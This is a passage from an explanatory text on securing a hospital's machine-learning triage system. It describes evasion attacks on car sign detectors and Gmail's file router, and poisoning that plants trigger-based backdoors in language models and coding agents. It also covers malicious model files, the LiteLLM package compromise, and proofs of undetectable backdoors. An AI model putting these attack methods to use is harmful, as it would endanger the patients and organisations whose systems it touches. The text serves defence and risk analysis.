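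In the papers that introduced them, the three attacks transferred to an unfamiliar detector 51.6 per cent of the time on average, but on the commercial cars they succeeded only 6.67 per cent of the time. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The original rates were again a poor predictor of success on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes.

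The cars' memory may be part of the explanation. The researchers displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still treated the sign as present. A tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose the car has n chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each independently with probability q. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, which has probability qⁿ, while faking one requires at least one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With five chances and q = 0.5, hiding works about 3 per cent of the time and faking about 97 per cent. A test that averages over frames would give 50 per cent for both.

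Later results with fake signs fit this account. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes road tests of two commercial systems using counterfeit speed-limit and "Children Crossing" signs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs, at ten runs per scenario. However, the counterfeits came from a different attack method, so memory may explain only part of the difference.

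The low rate for hidden signs is also less certain than it looks, because three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent for that combination, at 95 per cent confidence. Wang and colleagues had to drive at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, which probably gave the cars more chances to detect each sign than they would have at normal speed.

The hospital could build a similar memory into its queue. The model might rank a letter when it arrives and again when the patient's record has loaded, and the queue could keep the higher of the two categories. An attacker who wanted to delay an urgent case would then have to mislead the model twice, although a patient who wanted to jump the queue would need to mislead it only once.

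### Malware sent to the wrong scanner

In the stop-sign tests, the rest of the car limited the effect of the detector's errors. A system can also turn a minor error into a serious one, as happened in Gmail. Gmail checks attachments for malware in three steps. A fast program looks for signatures of known malware, a router determines the file's type, and a scanner specialised in that type examines the contents. Gmail uses the router because running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive.

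The router includes Magika, a neural network that Google also released as open-source software. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. If it labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner for Windows programs, which is poorly suited to finding PDF malware. The attacker then doesn't have to deceive the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

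Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that very small changes to a file can make Magika mislabel it. Because Gmail was using the weights that Google had published, the researchers could calculate how changing any byte would shift Magika's answer. They altered only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika mislabel 90 per cent of files. That is less than 1 per cent of what Magika reads, and about four millionths of a three-megabyte file.

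The 90 per cent is the success rate against Magika alone. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the whole pipeline with only one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus programs had not detected it. They also had to remove the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, and change the file further to evade rule-based detectors of file type. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. It still opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but a recipient with another operating system might have to restore the extension first.

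The researchers then looked for a defence that Gmail could use:

- A private copy of Magika, retrained from a different random starting point, cut the attacker's success rate with ten changed bytes from 90 to 35 per cent. An attacker who trained many substitute models, and looked for changes that fooled all of them, recovered most of the loss.
- Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training data, lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent when it covered changes of ten bytes, and to below 90 per cent when it covered 15.
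- The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles each 16-byte block with one round of the AES cipher, under a secret key, before the model reads it. Without the key, an attacker struggles to train a sufficiently similar substitute.

An attacker with 512 substitute models succeeded against this last defence only 20 per cent of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. The defence added less than a microsecond of computing time per file.

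The attacker who succeeded 90 per cent of the time before the defence had Gmail's actual weights, while the one who succeeded 20 per cent of the time after it had only substitutes. Some of the improvement therefore comes from keeping the weights private, as the result for the retrained copy suggests. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the defended model could still succeed, and that changing enough bytes, even at random, causes errors.

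Gmail added Magika because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools. This made Magika part of the trusted computing base for malware detection, although its developers had warned that they did not design it to resist attack.

The hospital's image classifier also acts as a router, because only the scanned pages it labels as letters go to the urgency model. If it labels a letter as a form, the urgency model never ranks that letter, and the supplier's 98 per cent figure offers no protection against this error. Sending every page of a new referral to the urgency model would take more computing time but would remove this weakness.

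### When a robust model is worth its cost

Nasr and colleagues dropped adversarial training partly because, at Gmail's scale, even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations have no immediate need for robust models. Robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on benign inputs. Attackers often have an easier way into the system than fooling the model, and defenders can often change the system around the model instead of making the model robust.

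Their argument rests on a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An error on an honest input costs cₙ and an error on an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as it does on honest inputs. The average cost per input is then

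normal model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

The paper's simplified equation omits a factor of z from one term, but its result for equal costs, z = pA, is correct. If the normal model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Among 10,000 inputs, the normal model gets all 100 attacks wrong, along with 495 of the 9,900 legitimate inputs, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05 per cent accuracy also makes 595 errors, spread over all the inputs.

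The result changes greatly if errors on attacks do more damage. The table gives the lowest accuracy at which a robust model breaks even with a normal model that is 95 per cent accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | An error on an attack costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05% | 47.3% |
| 0.1% | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| 0.01% | 94.99% | 94.06% |

No hospital would use a model that is wrong more than half the time, so in practice the 47.3 per cent means that any tolerable loss of accuracy would be worth accepting. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. In their example, an honest borrower who should not have received a loan may repay it, or a court may recover the money, whereas a fraudster moves it out of reach.

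The assumption about robust models is generous. If the robust model fails on half the attacks, then with equal costs and a 1 per cent attack rate it must be about 94.5 per cent accurate to break even. If it fails as often as the normal model, no loss of accuracy is worth accepting. That is realistic for many language model defences, given how often adaptive attacks defeated the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

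The assumption that every attack on the normal model does harm favours robustness, and the driving studies show that it can be very wrong. Suppose the hospital's booking tool refuses any request without a matching referral, and this rule stops 99 of every 100 successful attacks. The expected harm from an attack that fools the model then falls by a factor of 100, and the break-even accuracy rises from 47.3 per cent back to 94.05 per cent. With Gmail's router, by contrast, mislabelling an honest file does little harm, but mislabelling a malicious one may let malware through to the recipient.

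The cost of robust training also matters. Suppose it adds £100,000, the robust model is half a percentage point less accurate, 1 per cent of letters are attacks, and any error costs the hospital £10. The robust model then saves 4.5 pence per letter, so a hospital with 50,000 letters a year would take 44 years to recover the money. If an error on an attack costs £1,000 instead, it would take about 11 weeks.

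The result depends heavily on numbers that few organisations know. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions to set an upper limit on p. If the hospital's staff examined 300 random letters and found no attacks, they could be 95 per cent confident that p was below about 1 per cent, provided they would recognise an attack. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, they would need to examine about 3,000 letters and find no attacks.

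Raff and colleagues also rate different kinds of attack, using their own judgement. They consider it realistic for an outsider with partial or minimal knowledge of a model to trick it. They consider attacks that rely on full knowledge generally impractical, because getting that knowledge usually requires a break-in that would offer easier ways to cause harm. For instance, someone able to alter a medical image undetected could change the patient's record instead. This reasoning fails when the weights are public. Nasr and colleagues had full knowledge of Gmail's model without breaking into anything, and an outsider can download the hospital's base model.

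The paper makes exceptions for governments, banks and other valuable targets, and for companies that supply models to others, recommending that they pay more attention to robustness. In one of its eight case studies, researchers reverse-engineered an antivirus product made by Cylance and found that adding certain text strings to malware made the program classify it as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the only viable remedies in this case, because anyone could buy the product and study it. By contrast, in-person registration and cryptographic keys could largely have removed the weakness that fraudsters exploited when they used stolen photographs and deepfakes to deceive a Chinese government tax system and obtained $77 million.

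### What attackers spend

The share of inputs that are attacks depends partly on how much an attack costs. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) for signs that criminals were using academic researchers' methods. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The team went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model.

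The tricks on those pages were simple. In 25 cases the attacker had altered the styling of the company's name, in 23 the logo was blurry, and in 20 the attacker had cropped the image. Misspellings such as "Passwrd" hid words that the detector looked for. Nothing suggested that anyone had calculated the changes from a model's weights, although the researchers accept that they could not rule this out. Their sample also missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about.

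Spammers on Facebook also had to get past four layers of defence, which checked in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack were in the last layer. Blocked spammers typically could not tell which layer had stopped the post, so they learned little from being blocked.

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, four teams achieved a perfect score. The winners needed only 320 queries, but two people worked on the problem over 42 days, though this overstates their labour because they also waited to see how their rivals did. Another team, a single person, finished within 12 days using 608 queries. The fourth team used 9,982, probably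 with a program that required little human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that expertise and time should be counted too. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that calculating one deceptive input is easy for a criminal, and the hard part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

Language models have since made part of that work much cheaper. Automated attackers such as Shade and the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* produce the many varied attempts that the Sophos researcher considered expensive. These tools don't find victims or make money from successful attacks, and checking whether an attempt worked is easier in a test than in a real attack. Public weights can also make the older mathematical methods practical, as the Gmail study shows.

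Raff and colleagues expect that if organisations improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. At the hospital, an attacker would get feedback, because the booking tool emails a confirmation to the address in the letter, and the appointment date shows roughly how urgent the model judged the case to be. A program could send a letter, read the reply and revise the next letter. The hospital could keep this information from outsiders, without changing the model, by sending confirmations only to addresses it already holds for the patient or the referring doctor.

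## Attacks through training data, model files and software packages

The attacks described so far begin when a finished model receives a hostile input. An attacker can also act earlier, because a platform consists largely of material made by other people. The hospital trains its model on letters from outsiders, starts from a model file published by another organisation, and runs the model with free software packages from many maintainers. An attacker can plant hostile material in any of these before the hospital tests anything.

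### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants, usually a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a condition called the trigger. The trigger is often a particular string of characters.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make the actual next token more probable. Suppose a few hundred documents contain a string that appears nowhere else, always followed by the same kind of text. Learning this association improves the model's predictions on those documents. The rest of the data lacks the string, so it does little to correct the association, and the model's behaviour on ordinary text hardly changes. Tests with ordinary inputs miss this backdoor because they don't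 contain the string that triggers it.

Researchers used to describe the attacker's effort as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That share is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team trained 72 models in total, including extra runs with half and double the data and three random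 starting points for each set-up.

The attack aimed only to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The experiment measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

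The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

In that experiment, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. An outsider who writes to the hospital controls only the letter, because a clinician chooses the urgency label. A dishonest practice could still add an unusual closing phrase to its letters about urgent cases. If the model learned to associate the phrase with urgency, the practice could later add it to routine letters to get them marked urgent. Someone able to edit the archive could change the labels directly.

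The study does not establish whether such backdoors last. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. The researchers did not test realistic post-training, the later training stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

### Planted web text and backdoored agents

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, so an attacker can't assume that planted text will reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would survive if someone posted it in public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, without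 posting anything online. The text-extraction program kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those got through filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which an automated program could do. But this calculation combines results about different kinds of text. The planted comments were short, fluent questions and answers, while the documents in Souly's study ended in gibberish. Graf and colleagues also passed several kinds of poison through a step that rewrites web text for training. Rewriting removed the effect of gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false claims, so the attack behind the well-known figure of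 250 documents is one of the easier kinds to remove. Advertisements were useless to the attacker because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour, running a program of the attacker's choosing, and also tested the later training stages. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

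One kind of trigger was a rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that may already be on the victim's machine, such as a folder path containing a certain company's name. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries at the same task, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

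| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the rate for the ordinary-text trigger was 92.0 per cent after the first post-training stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. They also scored about the same as clean models on standard tests of ability (58.5 against 58.3 per cent for the largest), so a buyer could not have detected the backdoor with those tests.

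The 92.7 per cent figure counts the best of 32 tries, so it makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single try. The average success rate per try could be as low as 8 per cent. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is reasonable for an attack that takes over a machine.

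The amount of poison is a greater limitation of the result. In this experiment, 0.1 per cent of the data was about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. With only 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8 per cent, so chance plays a large part at these levels. A backdoor of this kind can survive with little poison, but the experiment does not show that it works often.

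The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor and found that larger models kept less of it after clean instruction training, with about 40 per cent of the effect remaining at 65 million parameters and under 15 per cent at 709 million. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that well-known companies also appear in ordinary text, which can correct a planted preference, while triggers rarely appear there. Neither study included a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

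Developers can defend against poisoned data by choosing their sources more carefully and by filtering. Filtering is difficult when poison looks like ordinary writing, as in Hu's most effective attack, where plain documents stated the trigger and the command as if describing normal procedure. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a classifier trained to sort fine-tuning examples into clean ones and four kinds of poison. The classifier was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and it labelled thousands of poisoned examples as clean.

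### Model files that run code

A poisoned model has to wait for its trigger. Some model files can harm the hospital as soon as a program opens them.

Many Python machine-learning programs save models with the pickle module or with joblib, a package that builds on it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. This documented behavior lets whoever writes the file make the loading program run code of their choice before the program has checked what kind of object it is receiving.

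The security company Palo Alto Networks attacked Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models, through a flaw in the Python software that customers used to upload models. *Pickle in the Middle*, a report by the company's research team, Unit 42, describes the flaw, which affected versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. The software first copied a model to a storage area called a bucket. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the software built a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region, so an outsider who knew both could predict the name.

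Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could take the name first by creating the bucket in their own account. The customer's software checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, then uploaded the model there. In the researchers' test, the attacker's program replaced the file about 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Google's service read the replacement about a second later. When the customer deployed the model, the serving container (the isolated environment in which the model runs) loaded the file and executed the attacker's code.

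That code obtained a credential belonging to the container. The researchers could use it to read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, list the names of the customer's datasets and tables, and read internal logs. The attacker needed no password from the victim. The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default bucket name and the bucket did not yet exist in that region.

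Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random element to the bucket's name on 31 March. On 15 April, in version 1.148.0, it added a check of the bucket's owner. According to The Hacker News (2026), Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

A perfect robustness score for the original model would not have prevented the attack, because the attack did not depend on the model's behaviour. The attacker could have substituted a working model with altered weights instead of a file that runs code. The customer would then have seen plausible answers from the wrong model.

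A flaw made public in June 2026 shows that weights aren't the only dangerous part of a downloaded model. Hugging Face runs a large public library of models, and its Transformers software loads them. By default, Transformers is set not to run code that comes with a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a model's configuration file could still make Transformers fetch and run code from an attacker's repository. The database lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, gives a narrower range starting at 4.56.0 and adds that the victim must also have installed an optional package called kernels.

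Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels, so the number of machines at risk was probably far below 232 million. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another failure of the same setting, in version 5.2.0, when loading one particular type of model.

### Stolen credentials in the LiteLLM release

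LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call language models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python users get their packages.

A few days later, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer gave their understanding of the cause in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). They believed the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically on its own code. The company had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, so its systems ran a compromised one. All the automated steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

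The malicious code searched each victim's machine for passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys and sent them to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, but in 1.82.8 installing the package was enough, as Willison (2026) notes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. Stolen credentials can let attackers publish more malicious packages, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar attack on the telnyx package after the same Trivy compromise.

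LiteLLM's March *Security Update* (2026) states that the malware was available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the package index and breaks the time down into 1 hour 19 minutes until a user first reported the malware and another 1 hour 13 minutes until staff quarantined it. There were more than 119,000 downloads in that time, but this is not a count of victims, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists 434,000 affected software pipelines, but it is an AI-generated summary and its numbers need confirmation.

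The attackers never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so even a customer who reviewed all of it would have found nothing wrong. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image used fixed versions of its packages.

Attackers have continued to distribute malware through software packages. In May 2026, they published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them from the model developer Mistral, in a single campaign, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Model repositories have also carried ordinary malware. The security company HiddenLayer found that a malicious repository on Hugging Face reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto Security. A script stole browser data and keys, but only if the victim ran it.

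None of these incidents involved altered weights, and the backdoors in the previous pages' experiments were planted by researchers.

Attacks through software packages are publicly reported more often than tampering with model weights, but they are also easier to detect. Malware that steals passwords makes network connections that a defender can notice, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with weights.

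### Checking a download

If the hospital wants to deploy a new open-weight model, it can start by requiring a file format that holds only data, such as safetensors, which stores arrays of numbers and a short header with their names, shapes and positions. A program that loads such a file reads the numbers without running any code from the file. This would have stopped the code in the Vertex AI attack, but it would not have stopped an attacker from substituting different weights. It also would not have protected against the Transformers flaw, which worked through the configuration file.

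A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can reveal that a model file has been swapped. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. The hospital can record the hash of the model it tested and have the server compute it again before each loading. In the Vertex AI test, the replacement file was nearly five times as large as the original, and comparing hashes before loading would have exposed it. The recorded hash must be stored where an attacker can't change it, because otherwise the attacker could replace both the model and the hash.

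A lock file does the same job for software packages by listing the exact version and hash of everything the hospital installs. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" is not enough because it records only names and versions. A hash doesn't show whether the first copy was safe, so anyone who created a lock file during the LiteLLM attack may have locked in the malware.

A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Models usually consist of several files, so the model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, lists the hash of every file and signs the list. Changing the configuration file then invalidates the signature, just as changing the weights does.

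Signatures are reliable only if the signing key is well protected. LiteLLM's attackers had the company's publishing passwords, and a signing key in the same environment would have let them sign the malware. Dholakia and Jaff therefore planned to separate the steps of the release process and to replace stored passwords with credentials that expire quickly. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0. Signatures also don't verify the quality of what the publisher signed. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web text and signs the result, the backdoored model will have a valid signature.

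### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a dataset, model or program came from and how it was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, sets levels of trust for software provenance records. At the first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At the third, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps that the software's developers control.

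The LiteLLM attackers bypassed the company's normal release process, so they could not easily have produced a genuine record from it. A customer that accepted only releases with such a record could have refused the malicious versions. PyPI recommends its own form of this safeguard, which uses a short-lived credential to tie each release to the project's usual workflow. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack.

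If an ordinary program's build process is reproducible, a second party can build it from the same source and compare hashes rather than rely on the record alone. This rarely works for models. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. Even with both fixed, processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the order matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Over a long training run such differences add up, and the two sets of weights get different hashes even though nobody has cheated. Retraining a large model would also cost far more than most customers could pay.

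Comparing how the two models behave, instead of their hashes, may not settle the sceptic's doubts, because clean and poisoned models performed almost identically on ordinary tasks in Hu's experiments. A training record is therefore only the trainer's own account unless someone observed the training or the hardware recorded it. The record is still useful if a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, because the hospital can check whether its model was trained on that dataset.

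Component inventories serve the same purpose for a whole platform. An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package and its version, and inventories for AI also list models and datasets. It should include indirect dependencies, because some LiteLLM users got it only through another package. On the day of the attack, the hospital could have used an inventory to check within minutes whether it ran version 1.82.8, although the inventory would not have shown beforehand that this version was malicious.

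### How many users take these precautions

PyPI used the LiteLLM attack to estimate how many installations were not pinned to a specific version. The malicious releases drew about 780 downloads per minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,700 or so installations per minute. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the newest version. The estimate counts installations, most of which are automated, so the share of organisations that pin their versions could be quite different.

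Pinning package versions can protect users from attacks like the one on LiteLLM, which caught those who updated immediately, but it can also leave them running versions with security flaws. A repaired version of Transformers came out on 4 March 2026, yet almost three months later about 23 per cent of weekly installations were still of vulnerable versions, by Pluto Security's count.

PyPI advises waiting a few days before installing a new release but letting security fixes through at once. A three-day delay would have avoided both the LiteLLM and telnyx malware, which PyPI quarantined within four hours. Waiting would not help against malware that stays hidden for weeks, and if everyone waited, there would be fewer early users to notice a problem. The hospital also needs someone to read security notices and decide which releases count as security fixes.

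These figures are for packages. The use of signatures on model files is harder to measure, because a repository's operators can count signed models but can't see whether customers check the signatures.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A model can contain a backdoor even if its file is intact and its signature valid. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases finding the backdoor by examining the model is impossible in practice. The attacker in these proofs is the party that trains the model, such as a company a bank hires to build a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making tiny changes, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

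The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The dishonest trainer takes an honest classifier and adds a check that reverses its answer when certain small details of the input form a valid signature on the rest. To find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one, a tester would have to forge a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, as cryptographers generally assume, no practical number of test inputs will reveal the backdoor. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. The guarantee holds only against testers who send inputs and observe answers, since someone who studied the model's internals might notice the added check.

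The second result is a backdoor that withstands full inspection, but only in two simple kinds of model. One transforms its inputs with randomly chosen wave functions and then learns how to weight the results. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer and random features. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with the weights and the training data, no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For the wave-function model, this assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the neural network, it assumes that it is hard to find a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random graph.

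Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. For the hospital's language model, the first result is a strong reason not to rely on tests that only send inputs. The second result shows that an inspection method can fail completely on some models, so a clean result from a scanner doesn't prove that there is no backdoor. But the proof doesn't extend to large language models, which have many layers, so it doesn't show that inspecting their weights is hopeless.

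Inspecting a model for backdoors is more promising against an outsider who poisoned the developer's data than against a dishonest developer. The proofs assume that the attacker trains the model and controls the training program or its random numbers, which someone who only plants text on the web does not. Goldwasser and colleagues cite existing statistical methods that suggest backdoors planted through data alone are likely to leave detectable traces.

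Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive it, but leave open whether those that withstand full inspection can too. The hospital's own fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee a clean model, and Hu's experiments suggest the same for backdoors planted through data.

The proofs also imply that a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier that nobody can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though a small change to any input can reverse its answer. Randomized smoothing still gives some protection, since even the holder of the secret key can't change the answer within the certified radius. But a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor that uses changes larger than that radius.

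Another remedy is for the customer to verify the training itself, by supplying the random numbers and requiring a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed program correctly. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training alone. It also suits only a customer who knows exactly which program to run. The hospital cannot ask for such a proof because it downloads a finished model.

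Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, since a backdoor has to produce a harmful action whatever its trigger. The hospital can do this by having its booking tool refuse requests without a matching referral, so that a backdoored model can't invent a patient's booking, and by blocking the model from sending records to outside addresses. These rules wouldn't stop the model from putting an urgent letter in the wrong category.

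## Serving software, hardware and remote attestation

Each letter passes through several programs and at least two processors before its urgency category reaches the queue. Even if the hospital's model is clean, anyone who controls one of those programs may be able to read the letter, or change the category after the model has given the right answer.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose the hospital rents a server with a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a language model's arithmetic. The hospital's software sends the letter and the prompt to a gateway, which checks who sent the request, records it and forwards it. An inference server then queues the request, groups it with others to keep the GPU busy, and passes it to the process that holds the model. That process usually runs in a container, which shares the core of the machine's operating system with other containers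 but should have access only to its own files.

The model's process copies the text to the GPU. The GPU produces the answer one token at a time and keeps intermediate results, called the KV cache, for the text it has already processed. Processes on the same machine often exchange data through shared memory, an area that all of them can read and write, because sending large arrays over a network would be slow.

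*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that on an ordinary server the prompt, the answer, the KV cache and the weights are unencrypted in memory. The operating system's administrators, and any intruder who gains the same privileges, can read them.

The gateway is an attractive target because it often stores the credentials for every model provider an organisation uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* describes two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that the security company Check Point published in October 2026. The first, a missing permission check, let anyone who could log in to an ordinary account, such as a hospital clerk's, change the gateway's configuration and potentially run code on it. The second let an account holder redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and expose the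 credentials for the model providers. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9.

### An error message that gave away a server

Triton is an open-source inference server from NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for AI. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company that found the flaws, describes an attack on Triton in 2025 that needed no password:

1. The attacker sends a very large request. Triton's Python component fails to get enough shared memory and returns an error message containing the full name of its private memory region.
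2. Triton lets customers register a shared memory region of their own, so that large inputs need not travel over the network. It didn't check whether a region belonged to the customer, so the attacker registers the private one under its leaked name.
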